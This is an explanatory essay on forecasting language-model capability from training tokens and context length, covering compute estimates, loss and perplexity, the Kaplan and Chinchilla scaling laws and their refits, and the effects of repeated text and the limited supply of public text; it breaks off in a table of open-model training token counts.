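# Forecasting AI Capability from Training Tokens and Context Length

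## What is being forecast, and the terms needed

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text one token at a time. A token is usually a word or part of a word. Forecasts of how capable these models will become often start from either the number of tokens a model is trained on or the size of its context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The simplest forecast is that ten times more training text, or a window ten times longer, will make models much more capable, and that further increases of this kind will lead to general intelligence.

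Some of the people building the models believe something close to this. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that only about seven things matter much to progress. They include raw computing power, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. He also said that a million tokens of context "can be days of human learning", and that making windows longer is an engineering problem. He guessed that existing methods would get a large part of the way to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but was not sure they would get all the way. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and counted data among those resources.

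*The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that context windows have been growing about thirtyfold a year. If a model records its work as screenshots, a million tokens hold about half an hour of computer use, and ten billion hold about eight months. If text and audio are enough, 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience. The window a model needs to learn a job therefore changes by a factor of a couple of hundred depending on whether it has to remember screenshots or only text and audio.

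It is easy to be misled by old results when forecasting AI capability. In Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*, the example of a task on which bigger models had not yet shown much improvement was proving a substantive new theorem without help. The strongest models of late 2026 can do this, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Developers also increasingly use them to build the next models, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

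Nobody can read capability off a token count. Getting from one to the other takes four inferences:

1. More training tokens, or a longer window, will lower the model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting text.
2. Lower loss will bring higher scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.
3. The trend in past scores will continue into future ones.
4. High enough scores will amount to general intelligence.

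Any of these can hold while the next one fails. A forecaster who gave each an 80 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole chain about 41 percent. (The conclusion could still come true by some other route, so this is the strength of the argument and not the probability of general intelligence.)

The last inference also needs a definition of artificial general intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, define it mainly as systems that match or outdo people at most economically valuable work across many fields. Other definitions give very different dates. In one large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 2116. *AI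 in 2030* confidently extrapolates many benchmarks to 2030 but deliberately gives no date for general intelligence. Its reasons are that benchmarks may leave out the tasks AI finds hardest, and that nobody knows how much more scaling it would take to close the remaining gaps.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

English text has roughly four tokens for every three words. Epoch AI estimates that the first Harry Potter novel has about 75,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, so a context window of a million tokens holds about ten copies.

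A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it that training sets. Most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections between its simple processing units, and people often use the two words interchangeably. Write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, an early and influential OpenAI study of how loss depends on scale, use the estimate that became standard:

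$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust every parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, 4N. The total is about 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. For comparison, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

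The formula implies that ten times more training text requires ten times more compute even if the model stays the same size, so a forecast about data is also a forecast about spending. It also implies that when a developer gets a better result by training a bigger model on more text, the improvement alone isn't enough to tell how much the text contributed.

The formula also understates the work needed for long inputs, because it leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the input. By the paper's count, this extra work equals the per-parameter work once the number of tokens in the input is twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that stands for each token inside the model. For a width of 10,000, that happens at 120,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used inputs of 1,024 tokens, so they could safely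 ignore this work.

### Pretraining, loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the first stage of training. The model starts with random weights, and at each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program computes an error by comparing those probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the weights to make the actual text more likely (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*). It repeats this for each new batch of text, through trillions of tokens.

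Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose every word is one token and the model assigns these probabilities to the words that come next:

| Text so far | Actual next word | Probability assigned | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 |

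The average of the last column, 2.30, is the loss. Its exponential, e^2.30 ≈ 10, is the perplexity. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.20 and the rest stayed the same, the loss would fall to 2.07 and the perplexity to about 8. Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. "Pretraining loss" normally means the loss on text held back from training, because a model could do well on its training text by memorising it.

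With logarithms to base 2, the same average gives the number of bits per token that an ideal compression program would need to store the text using the model's predictions. It follows mathematically that a good predictor is a good compressor. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a better compressor, and that progress in compression is the key thing to track. This claim is empirical and needs evidence that lower loss goes with better performance on tasks.

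Loss figures from different sources are rarely comparable, because they depend on the text being predicted and on how the developer splits it into tokens. OpenAI's published curve, for example, uses a held-back sample of the company's own code. Tokenization matters because longer tokens are harder to guess. Some developers report bits per byte instead, which removes the effect of tokenization but still depends on the text. No model can reach zero loss, because people don't write perfectly predictable text. The loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor is called the irreducible loss.

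### The reinforcement learning stage

After pretraining, developers train the model further. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks and training rewards successful answers or actions, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things this stage teaches. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study with McCandlish and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

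Forecasts based on pretraining loss alone can miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift more widely. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computation while the model works on a task, though larger pretraining runs also continue to help.

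A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a long record of progress must combine results from several tests.

### Training tokens and context tokens

Training a model on more data is quite different from giving it longer inputs to read, but the two are easy to confuse because both are measured in tokens.

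Each training token makes a tiny, lasting change to the model's weights, which affects everything the model does afterwards for every user. A context token is one the model reads while in use, as part of a question, a document or a record of its own earlier work. It doesn't change the weights, and it affects the model's output only while it remains in the context window.

Models can still learn from context in a useful sense, which researchers call in-context learning. Amodei told Patel about giving an early model a list of houses with their sizes and prices. The model continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line to numbers it had never seen, though not very well. Amodei places in-context learning somewhere between short-term and long-term human learning, and pretraining somewhere between human learning and evolution. These analogies are loose, but they explain why someone might expect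 training tokens to give a model broad knowledge and skill, and context tokens to make it familiar with a particular job.

The quantities also differ greatly in size. GPT-3, the OpenAI model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters but a window of just over 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, according to the essay site The Long Context. Even a window of 10 million tokens would hold only a millionth of a 10-trillion-token training set. The stated size of a window is only an upper limit. Patel objected that people report models getting worse at using very long inputs, and Amodei replied that this may happen when a developer trains a model on short inputs and then offers it with a longer window. Lengthening the window can therefore require a change in training.

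### Power laws

Most formulas for loss are power laws. With tokens as the input, the simplest version is

$$L(D) = \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}}$$

where A and α are constants that a researcher fits to measurements. What defines a power law is that multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by the same factor. Take an invented case in which every tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the loss by 0.8. If the loss is 5.00 at one billion tokens, it is 4.00 at ten billion, 3.20 at a hundred billion and 2.56 at a trillion. On ordinary axes these points make a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, they make a straight line.

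The straight line looks like steady progress, and in percentage terms it is. But each equal step along the bottom costs ten times as much as the one before, and equal reductions in the loss itself cost ever larger multiples:

| Reduction in loss | Tokens must grow by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 5 to 4 | 10 |
| 4 to 3 | about 19 |
| 3 to 2 | about 66 |
| 2 to 1 | about 1,280 |

Measured exponents are similarly small. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent, and their exponent for tokens was close to the made-up one used here.

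Under Altman's formula, by contrast, intelligence grows as the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase adds the same fixed amount. "Ten times more text" is then one step, and whether that makes a model "much more capable" depends on the size of the step, which the formula doesn't specify. Charts with a logarithmic axis for the input alone similarly hide how much more input each gain requires. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* observes that many people got excited about OpenAI's early results on test-time compute, the computation a trained model spends on a task, because they misread such charts.

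### Reading a curve past its data

Interpolation means estimating a value between measured points, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Almost every forecast of future models extrapolates. Kaplan and colleagues used datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, so applying their curve to 10 trillion tokens means going more than 400 times past their largest dataset. They saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end of their data, but noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

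Some of the uncertainty in an extrapolation is about coefficients. If the factor in the invented example were 0.81 instead of 0.80, the predicted loss at 10 trillion tokens would be 2.15 instead of 2.05. More measurements reduce this kind of uncertainty, and ordinary error bars describe it.

Uncertainty about the form of the curve is worse. Suppose the true loss has an irreducible part of 1, and only the remainder shrinks, by a quarter for each tenfold increase in tokens:

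| Training tokens | Power law with no floor | Power law with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 100 billion | 3.20 | 3.25 |
| 10 trillion | 2.05 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 trillion | 1.31 | 1.71 |

A researcher with slightly noisy measurements up to 100 billion tokens could not tell these two curves apart, yet enough money would bring the loss down to 0.9 on only one of them. The error bars around either fit would not reflect this uncertainty, because they are calculated assuming the chosen formula is correct.

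Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports measured losses of 0.890, 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587 bits per byte at successive tenfold steps in compute. A pure power law would give the same percentage fall at each step, but these falls are about 13, 16 and 9 percent. The smaller last fall might mean the loss is approaching a floor, or it might be noise, and four points are too few to tell.

Trends over time can also speed up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight segments to OpenAI's published losses by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Someone who fitted a single line in January 2026 could have estimated the slope up to then almost exactly and still have badly underestimated how much the loss would fall over the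 rest of the year.

A partial remedy is to fit several forms and see which best predicts data left out of the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures of capability, with forms including a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that keeps getting steeper. This test can rule out forms that already predict badly, but not a bend in the trend beyond the data collected so far.

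## How prediction error falls as training tokens increase

The most widely used formula for how loss depends on training tokens comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this to the results:

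$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, because a small model can't capture every pattern in the text even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. Both extra losses shrink towards zero as power laws when N and D grow, so the total approaches E.

If the model stays the same size, more text reduces only the last term, so the loss can never fall below E + A/N^α.

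The fitted exponents determine how quickly each term shrinks. Theory for simpler settings suggests values around one half, which would mean that four times as many tokens halve the token term. Hoffmann and colleagues got α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With that β, halving the token term takes about twelve times as many tokens.

To fit the formula, they recorded the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the final loss for each run. A program started with a guess for the five constants, used the formula to predict each run's loss, and measured the mismatch between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. It then adjusted the constants until it couldn't reduce the mismatch. They measured the mismatch with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs don't dominate the fit. This kind of search can stop at constants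 that are better than nearby values but not the best overall, so they ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting combinations and kept the best result. The other published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

These values are for one dataset and one tokenizer, and the models mostly saw the text no more than once. Repeated text reduces prediction error less than the same amount of new text.

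### Bigger models or more text?

Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the formula mainly to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size (N) and training tokens (D). Compute is roughly 6ND, so increasing one means reducing the other. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By their estimate, a developer with ten times as much compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text.

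Developers mostly followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than two tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues tackled the question in three ways. They trained models of each size for four different lengths and noted which had the lowest loss at each level of compute. They also fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Plotted against size, the loss at a given budget forms a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find the bottom. The third method used the formula. At fixed compute, making the model 1 percent bigger means training it on 1 percent less text. The parameter term falls by about α percent of its value, and the token term rises by about β percent of its value. The best split is where these changes cancel:

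$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \quad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

All three methods gave exponents near one half for both parameters and tokens (the formula gave 0.46 and 0.54, respectively). With ten times more compute, the model should therefore be about three times bigger and be trained on about three times more text.

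They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gave rise to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and scored higher on most benchmarks. They warned that Chinchilla was also more likely to have seen some of the test text, because it trained on four times as much text. In a smaller test at 10²¹ operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, about the size Kaplan and colleagues' law recommended.

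Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their large disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues mainly to the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how much each batch of text changes the weights. Developers usually start it high and lower it during training, and the loss reaches its best value only once the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models. If a schedule is set for 130 billion tokens and a researcher measures the loss after 20 billion, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models also had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in the trend as models grew, so a projection from small models alone would differ from one that included larger models.

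Parameter counting also mattered, because Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. By their formulas, a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 39 million parameters in the table and 85 million elsewhere. A model with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, roughly the shape of GPT-3, has 0.6 billion in the table and 174 billion elsewhere. Leaving out the table therefore omits nearly a third of the small model's parameters but almost none of the large one's, which distorts the trend between them.

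Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) report in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, that Porian and colleagues later reproduced both studies' results by changing a handful of such choices. These were how gradually the learning rate rises at the start, how it falls afterwards, which parameters to count, and a few other training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, summarise the same work without mentioning the fall in the learning rate, so it is unclear how much that factor, Hoffmann and colleagues' own explanation, contributed. Either way, the disagreement came from how the researchers ran their experiments and counted parameters, and the first answer guided some expensive training runs before anyone corrected it.

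### Ten times more text, under two fits of the same data

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original Chinchilla data points from the colours and positions of dots in a published chart. They left out five outliers, refitted the Chinchilla formula and got noticeably different constants. E rose to 1.8172, A to 482.01 and B to 2,085.43, and the exponents became α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

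Suppose a developer keeps the model the same size and increases the training text from 1 trillion tokens to 10 trillion and then 100 trillion. Only the token term changes. Hoffmann and colleagues rounded β to 0.28 in the published paper, but its source files contain the more precise value of 0.2849, so there are three versions to compare:

| | Published, β = 0.28 | Unrounded, β = 0.2849 | Refit, β = 0.3658 |
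|---|---|---|---|
| Token term at 1 trillion | 0.179 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| Token term at 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Token term at 100 trillion | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| Gain from the first tenfold increase | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.048 |
| Gain from the second tenfold increase | 0.045 | 0.039 | 0.021 |

As training tokens increase from 1 trillion to 10 trillion, the predicted loss falls nearly twice as much with the published coefficients as with the refit. Over the next tenfold increase, it falls more than twice as much. Rounding one exponent to two decimal places accounts for about a quarter of the difference over the first increase. In the refit, even unlimited text would lower the loss by only 0.085 from its value at 1 trillion tokens. The published coefficients give that same reduction from the first tenfold increase alone.

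The first tenfold increase lowers perplexity by about 8 percent with the published coefficients, or about 5 percent with the refitted ones. Both reductions seem small, but the size of a change in loss does not measure its effect on what a model can do.

The refit is more credible. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements look negligible. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake. The mistake also explains why the paper reported an implausibly narrow range for one of its exponents, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The refit also gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the other two methods and Chinchilla itself,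 whereas the original coefficients imply about 70.

The fit still has substantial uncertainty. Reading losses from colours is accurate only to about 0.01, and the standard error on B is 1,293, more than half the estimated value of B. Errors in B and β largely offset each other within the range of the data, so the curve in that range is much better determined than either constant.

The same kind of offsetting makes the disagreement between the fits hard to see. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of the experiments, the unrounded original fit gives a loss of 2.531 and the refit gives 2.530. The refit has a higher floor and a smaller token term, and these differences cancel almost exactly. As the number of training tokens increases, the token term shrinks while the floor stays constant, so the differences no longer cancel.

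### Why the fits are fragile

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, investigated how common this problem is. They fitted the standard formula in the standard way to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. They then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well, and compared the predictions of all these fits at 300 times the largest training compute in the data. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

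Some of this spread comes from a poor search for the best fit. The standard procedure left a mismatch 2 to 180 percent above the smallest possible, so a better program would narrow the spread. But on an artificial dataset, two fits with mismatches within 1 percent of the smallest possible still implied a 75-fold difference in compute at 300 times the range of the data.

The loss curve is so flat that, with the refit's constants and starting from Chinchilla's size, 14 times more compute lowers the loss by only about 0.06. A forecast can therefore be nearly right about the loss of a planned run but badly wrong about the compute needed to reach a target loss.

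The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues' law for tokens, which applies when the model is large enough not to be the limit, has no floor:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

The formula, extended far past the data it was fitted to, gives a loss of 1.46 at 1 trillion tokens and 1.17 at 10 trillion. This drop of 0.29 is six times the one the refit gives, though the comparison is rough because the text and tokenization differ.

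In the Chinchilla formula, extra training tokens lower the loss by the same amount for models of every size, because the token term doesn't contain model size, N. Kaplan and colleagues' full formula combines N and the number of tokens, D, inside one power, so extra tokens lower the loss more for a large model than for a small one. *Skaling* (2026) keeps separate exponents but adds a similar link between N and D. On one large public set of runs, it cut the error in extrapolating to more tokens by more than half, but for the most distant runs it improved on the Chinchilla form by only about 6 percent.

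Even with the right formula, poorly tuned training runs can produce a misleading forecast. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one of 268 million. The results depended most on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 combinations at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, about 8 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. If small models are badly tuned and large ones are well tuned, some of the apparent benefit of scale comes from better settings.

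They also found that lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error of the extrapolation by 98 percent, and that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. The second result seems to conflict with the history of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws, but the way parameters are counted may affect the estimated best ratio of tokens to parameters more than it affects predictions of a model's loss.

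Many published scaling laws are hard to check. Of the 51 papers Li and colleagues surveyed, only 19 included their analysis code, and 23 didn't describe how they optimised the fit. Among those that gave the number of data points, most used fewer than 50.

The advice on how to split a compute budget seems more robust than the loss forecasts. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the parabola method gives biased answers even on noise-free data. For Meta's Llama 3 figures, the bias led to a model that was somewhat too small and wasted an estimated $1.4 million of compute, a modest sum for a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Near the optimal model size, a moderate error in size barely raises the loss, but a loss forecast many times past the data doesn't have the same tolerance for error.

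### How far the laws have held

Marin's *About Delphi* reports the best-documented successful long-range forecast. Marin is a team that trains language models in the open, and Delphi is a series of models it built to study scaling. The team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models and registered its forecast for the largest one in advance. That model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens. Its training used 10²³ operations, 300 times more compute than the forecast needed. The forecast was within 0.2 percent of the final loss.

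OpenAI reported that it accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute, according to *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a researcher's essay on the theory of scaling laws.

These distances are shorter when measured in tokens. If parameters and tokens grow by the same factor, 300 times more compute means about 17 times more tokens, and 10,000 times more compute means about 100 times more. So a tenfold increase in tokens is within the range that forecasters have predicted successfully, provided the model grows too and the training recipe stays consistent.

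A small percentage error in predicted loss can also be large relative to the improvement from more training, because most of the loss is irreducible. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger ones. The power law's average error was 1.34 percent, and a form that allows some curvature reduced this to 0.79 percent. On a loss of 2, an error of 1.34 percent is 0.027, more than half the reduction in loss that the refit predicts for a tenfold increase from 1 trillion tokens. Marin's 0.2 percent error would be 0.004, which is small enough to be useful.

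Marin's result is good evidence that a careful team can find a scaling law that holds far beyond the data used to fit it. Mlodozeniec and Frei's work implies that a close fit to small runs isn't enough to identify such a law. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely be extrapolated, and only 13 of the 51 papers they reviewed trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

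### Training far beyond 20 tokens per parameter

The ratio of 20 is best only for a developer who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Companies also have to pay to run the model afterwards. Each token a model reads or writes takes about 2N operations, so a model a quarter of the size costs about a quarter as much to use. Overtraining, which means training a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, can therefore make sense. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

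The refit gives a sense of the trade. These two models would have the same loss, 2.02:

| | Near the best ratio | Overtrained |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 34 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.64 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Training operations | 1.3 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token in use | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The smaller model takes about 5.5 times more compute to train but less than a quarter as much to run. It makes up the difference after processing about 11 trillion tokens. With 100 million users, that's roughly one Harry Potter novel each. (The figures are only illustrative, because 15 trillion tokens is 30 times more than the longest run behind the formula.)

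Each extra token lowers the loss much less when a model is overtrained. For the 8-billion-parameter model, doubling the training tokens from 160 billion to 320 billion lowers the loss by 0.037, but doubling them from 15 trillion to 30 trillion lowers it by only 0.007. At 15 trillion tokens, doubling the number of parameters instead would lower the loss by 0.037, about five times as much.

The effect of ten times more text depends heavily on the starting point and on whether the model also grows. Training the overtrained model on 150 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion would lower its loss by about 0.018. The 34-billion-parameter model's loss would fall by about 0.115 with ten times more text and ten times more parameters, but that would take a hundred times more compute.

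## Repeated text, data quality and the supply of new tokens

The loss formulas treat every training token as equally valuable. That assumption was reasonable for experiments with mostly unrepeated text from similar sources, but not for a developer who wants ten times more text than last year. The developer can collect new text, repeat old text, filter less strictly, or generate more text with a model, and each option lowers the loss by a different amount per token.

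### Training on the same text again

One full pass through a dataset is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to about 9 billion parameters, to measure what later epochs add. They replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count, D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect:

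$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R\* is a constant fitted to the runs, and Lyu (2026) gives its value as 15.39. When R is small, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost as much as new ones. As R grows, D′ levels off at U(1 + R\*).

| Epochs | Equivalent fresh text, as a multiple of the unique text |
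|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 |

In one of the largest comparisons in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models", a model trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once. The usual rule of thumb became that training on the same data for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on new data.

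The formula has a serious gap, because it never predicts harm from another epoch. In reality a model can overfit, memorising details of its training text that don't help it predict other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the loss rise partway through some runs, such as those with 44 epochs, and acknowledged that their formula badly underestimated the final loss of these runs.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how good a model could get with a fixed 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. With standard settings, training for too many epochs or using too many parameters raised the loss. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much of the problem was too little weight decay, a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest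 models was about 30 times the usual one. With that change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered it further. They estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best one, even with unlimited compute.

How much a model can learn from a fixed text therefore depends on the training method, and R\* describes one method. But the prediction that the gain will persist in today's large training sets is an extrapolation, because they are more than 100,000 times larger than 200 million tokens.

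Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fixed the gap in the formula. They counted repeated tokens in full and added a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where P measures how badly a given training method overfits. The penalty is larger for big models and small datasets. Each extra epoch reduces the token term by less than the one before, but adds the same penalty, so eventually the loss starts to rise.

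They tested the advice that follows from a fuller version of this law by training the model that each law recommended. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations:

| Law followed | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

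A model trained according to the Chinchilla recommendation had reached a perplexity of 18.95 with half as much compute. Doubling the compute made the model worse. Lovelace and colleagues also found that raising weight decay to ten times its usual value cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent, which fits the earlier result from Kim and colleagues.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each run with repeated text, they looked up how much fresh text would give a model of the same size the same loss. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh ones. The number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was about

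$$R_c \approx 2.7\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

That is four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. Overtrained models can apparently tolerate more repetition, though this formula comes from models with at most 361 million parameters. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, by Yan et al. (2026), also concludes, from theory and some tests on language models, that the number of epochs that does no harm depends on the dataset and isn't always four.

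Of the runs on repeated text that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text, about a quarter ended with a higher loss. The order of the text also affected the loss. With the same token counts, repeating one chunk several times before moving on to the next raised it by as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

Their most important finding for forecasting is that larger models benefit from fewer repetitions of the same text. With unique text fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. If models keep growing and the supply of text doesn't, repetition will become less useful.

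### How much text is left?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimated the supply of public text written by people. It started from an estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. At roughly 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to over 400 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number gave a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

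From experiments on filtering, they then judged that developers could use 10 to 40 percent of the web's text, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse. They multiplied the remainder by up to 5, because models can train on the same text several times. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised work, gives the result as about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure already includes repetition, so a forecaster who also assumes four epochs counts the repeats twice.

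Training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, the largest training run would use the whole supply between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. Overtraining would bring the date forward, to 2027 if developers used five times the usual number of tokens per parameter.

Token counts for the most advanced closed models are mostly secret, but many developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, publish theirs. The counts below come from the *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public list of such models, and from the developers' reports *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

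| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion |
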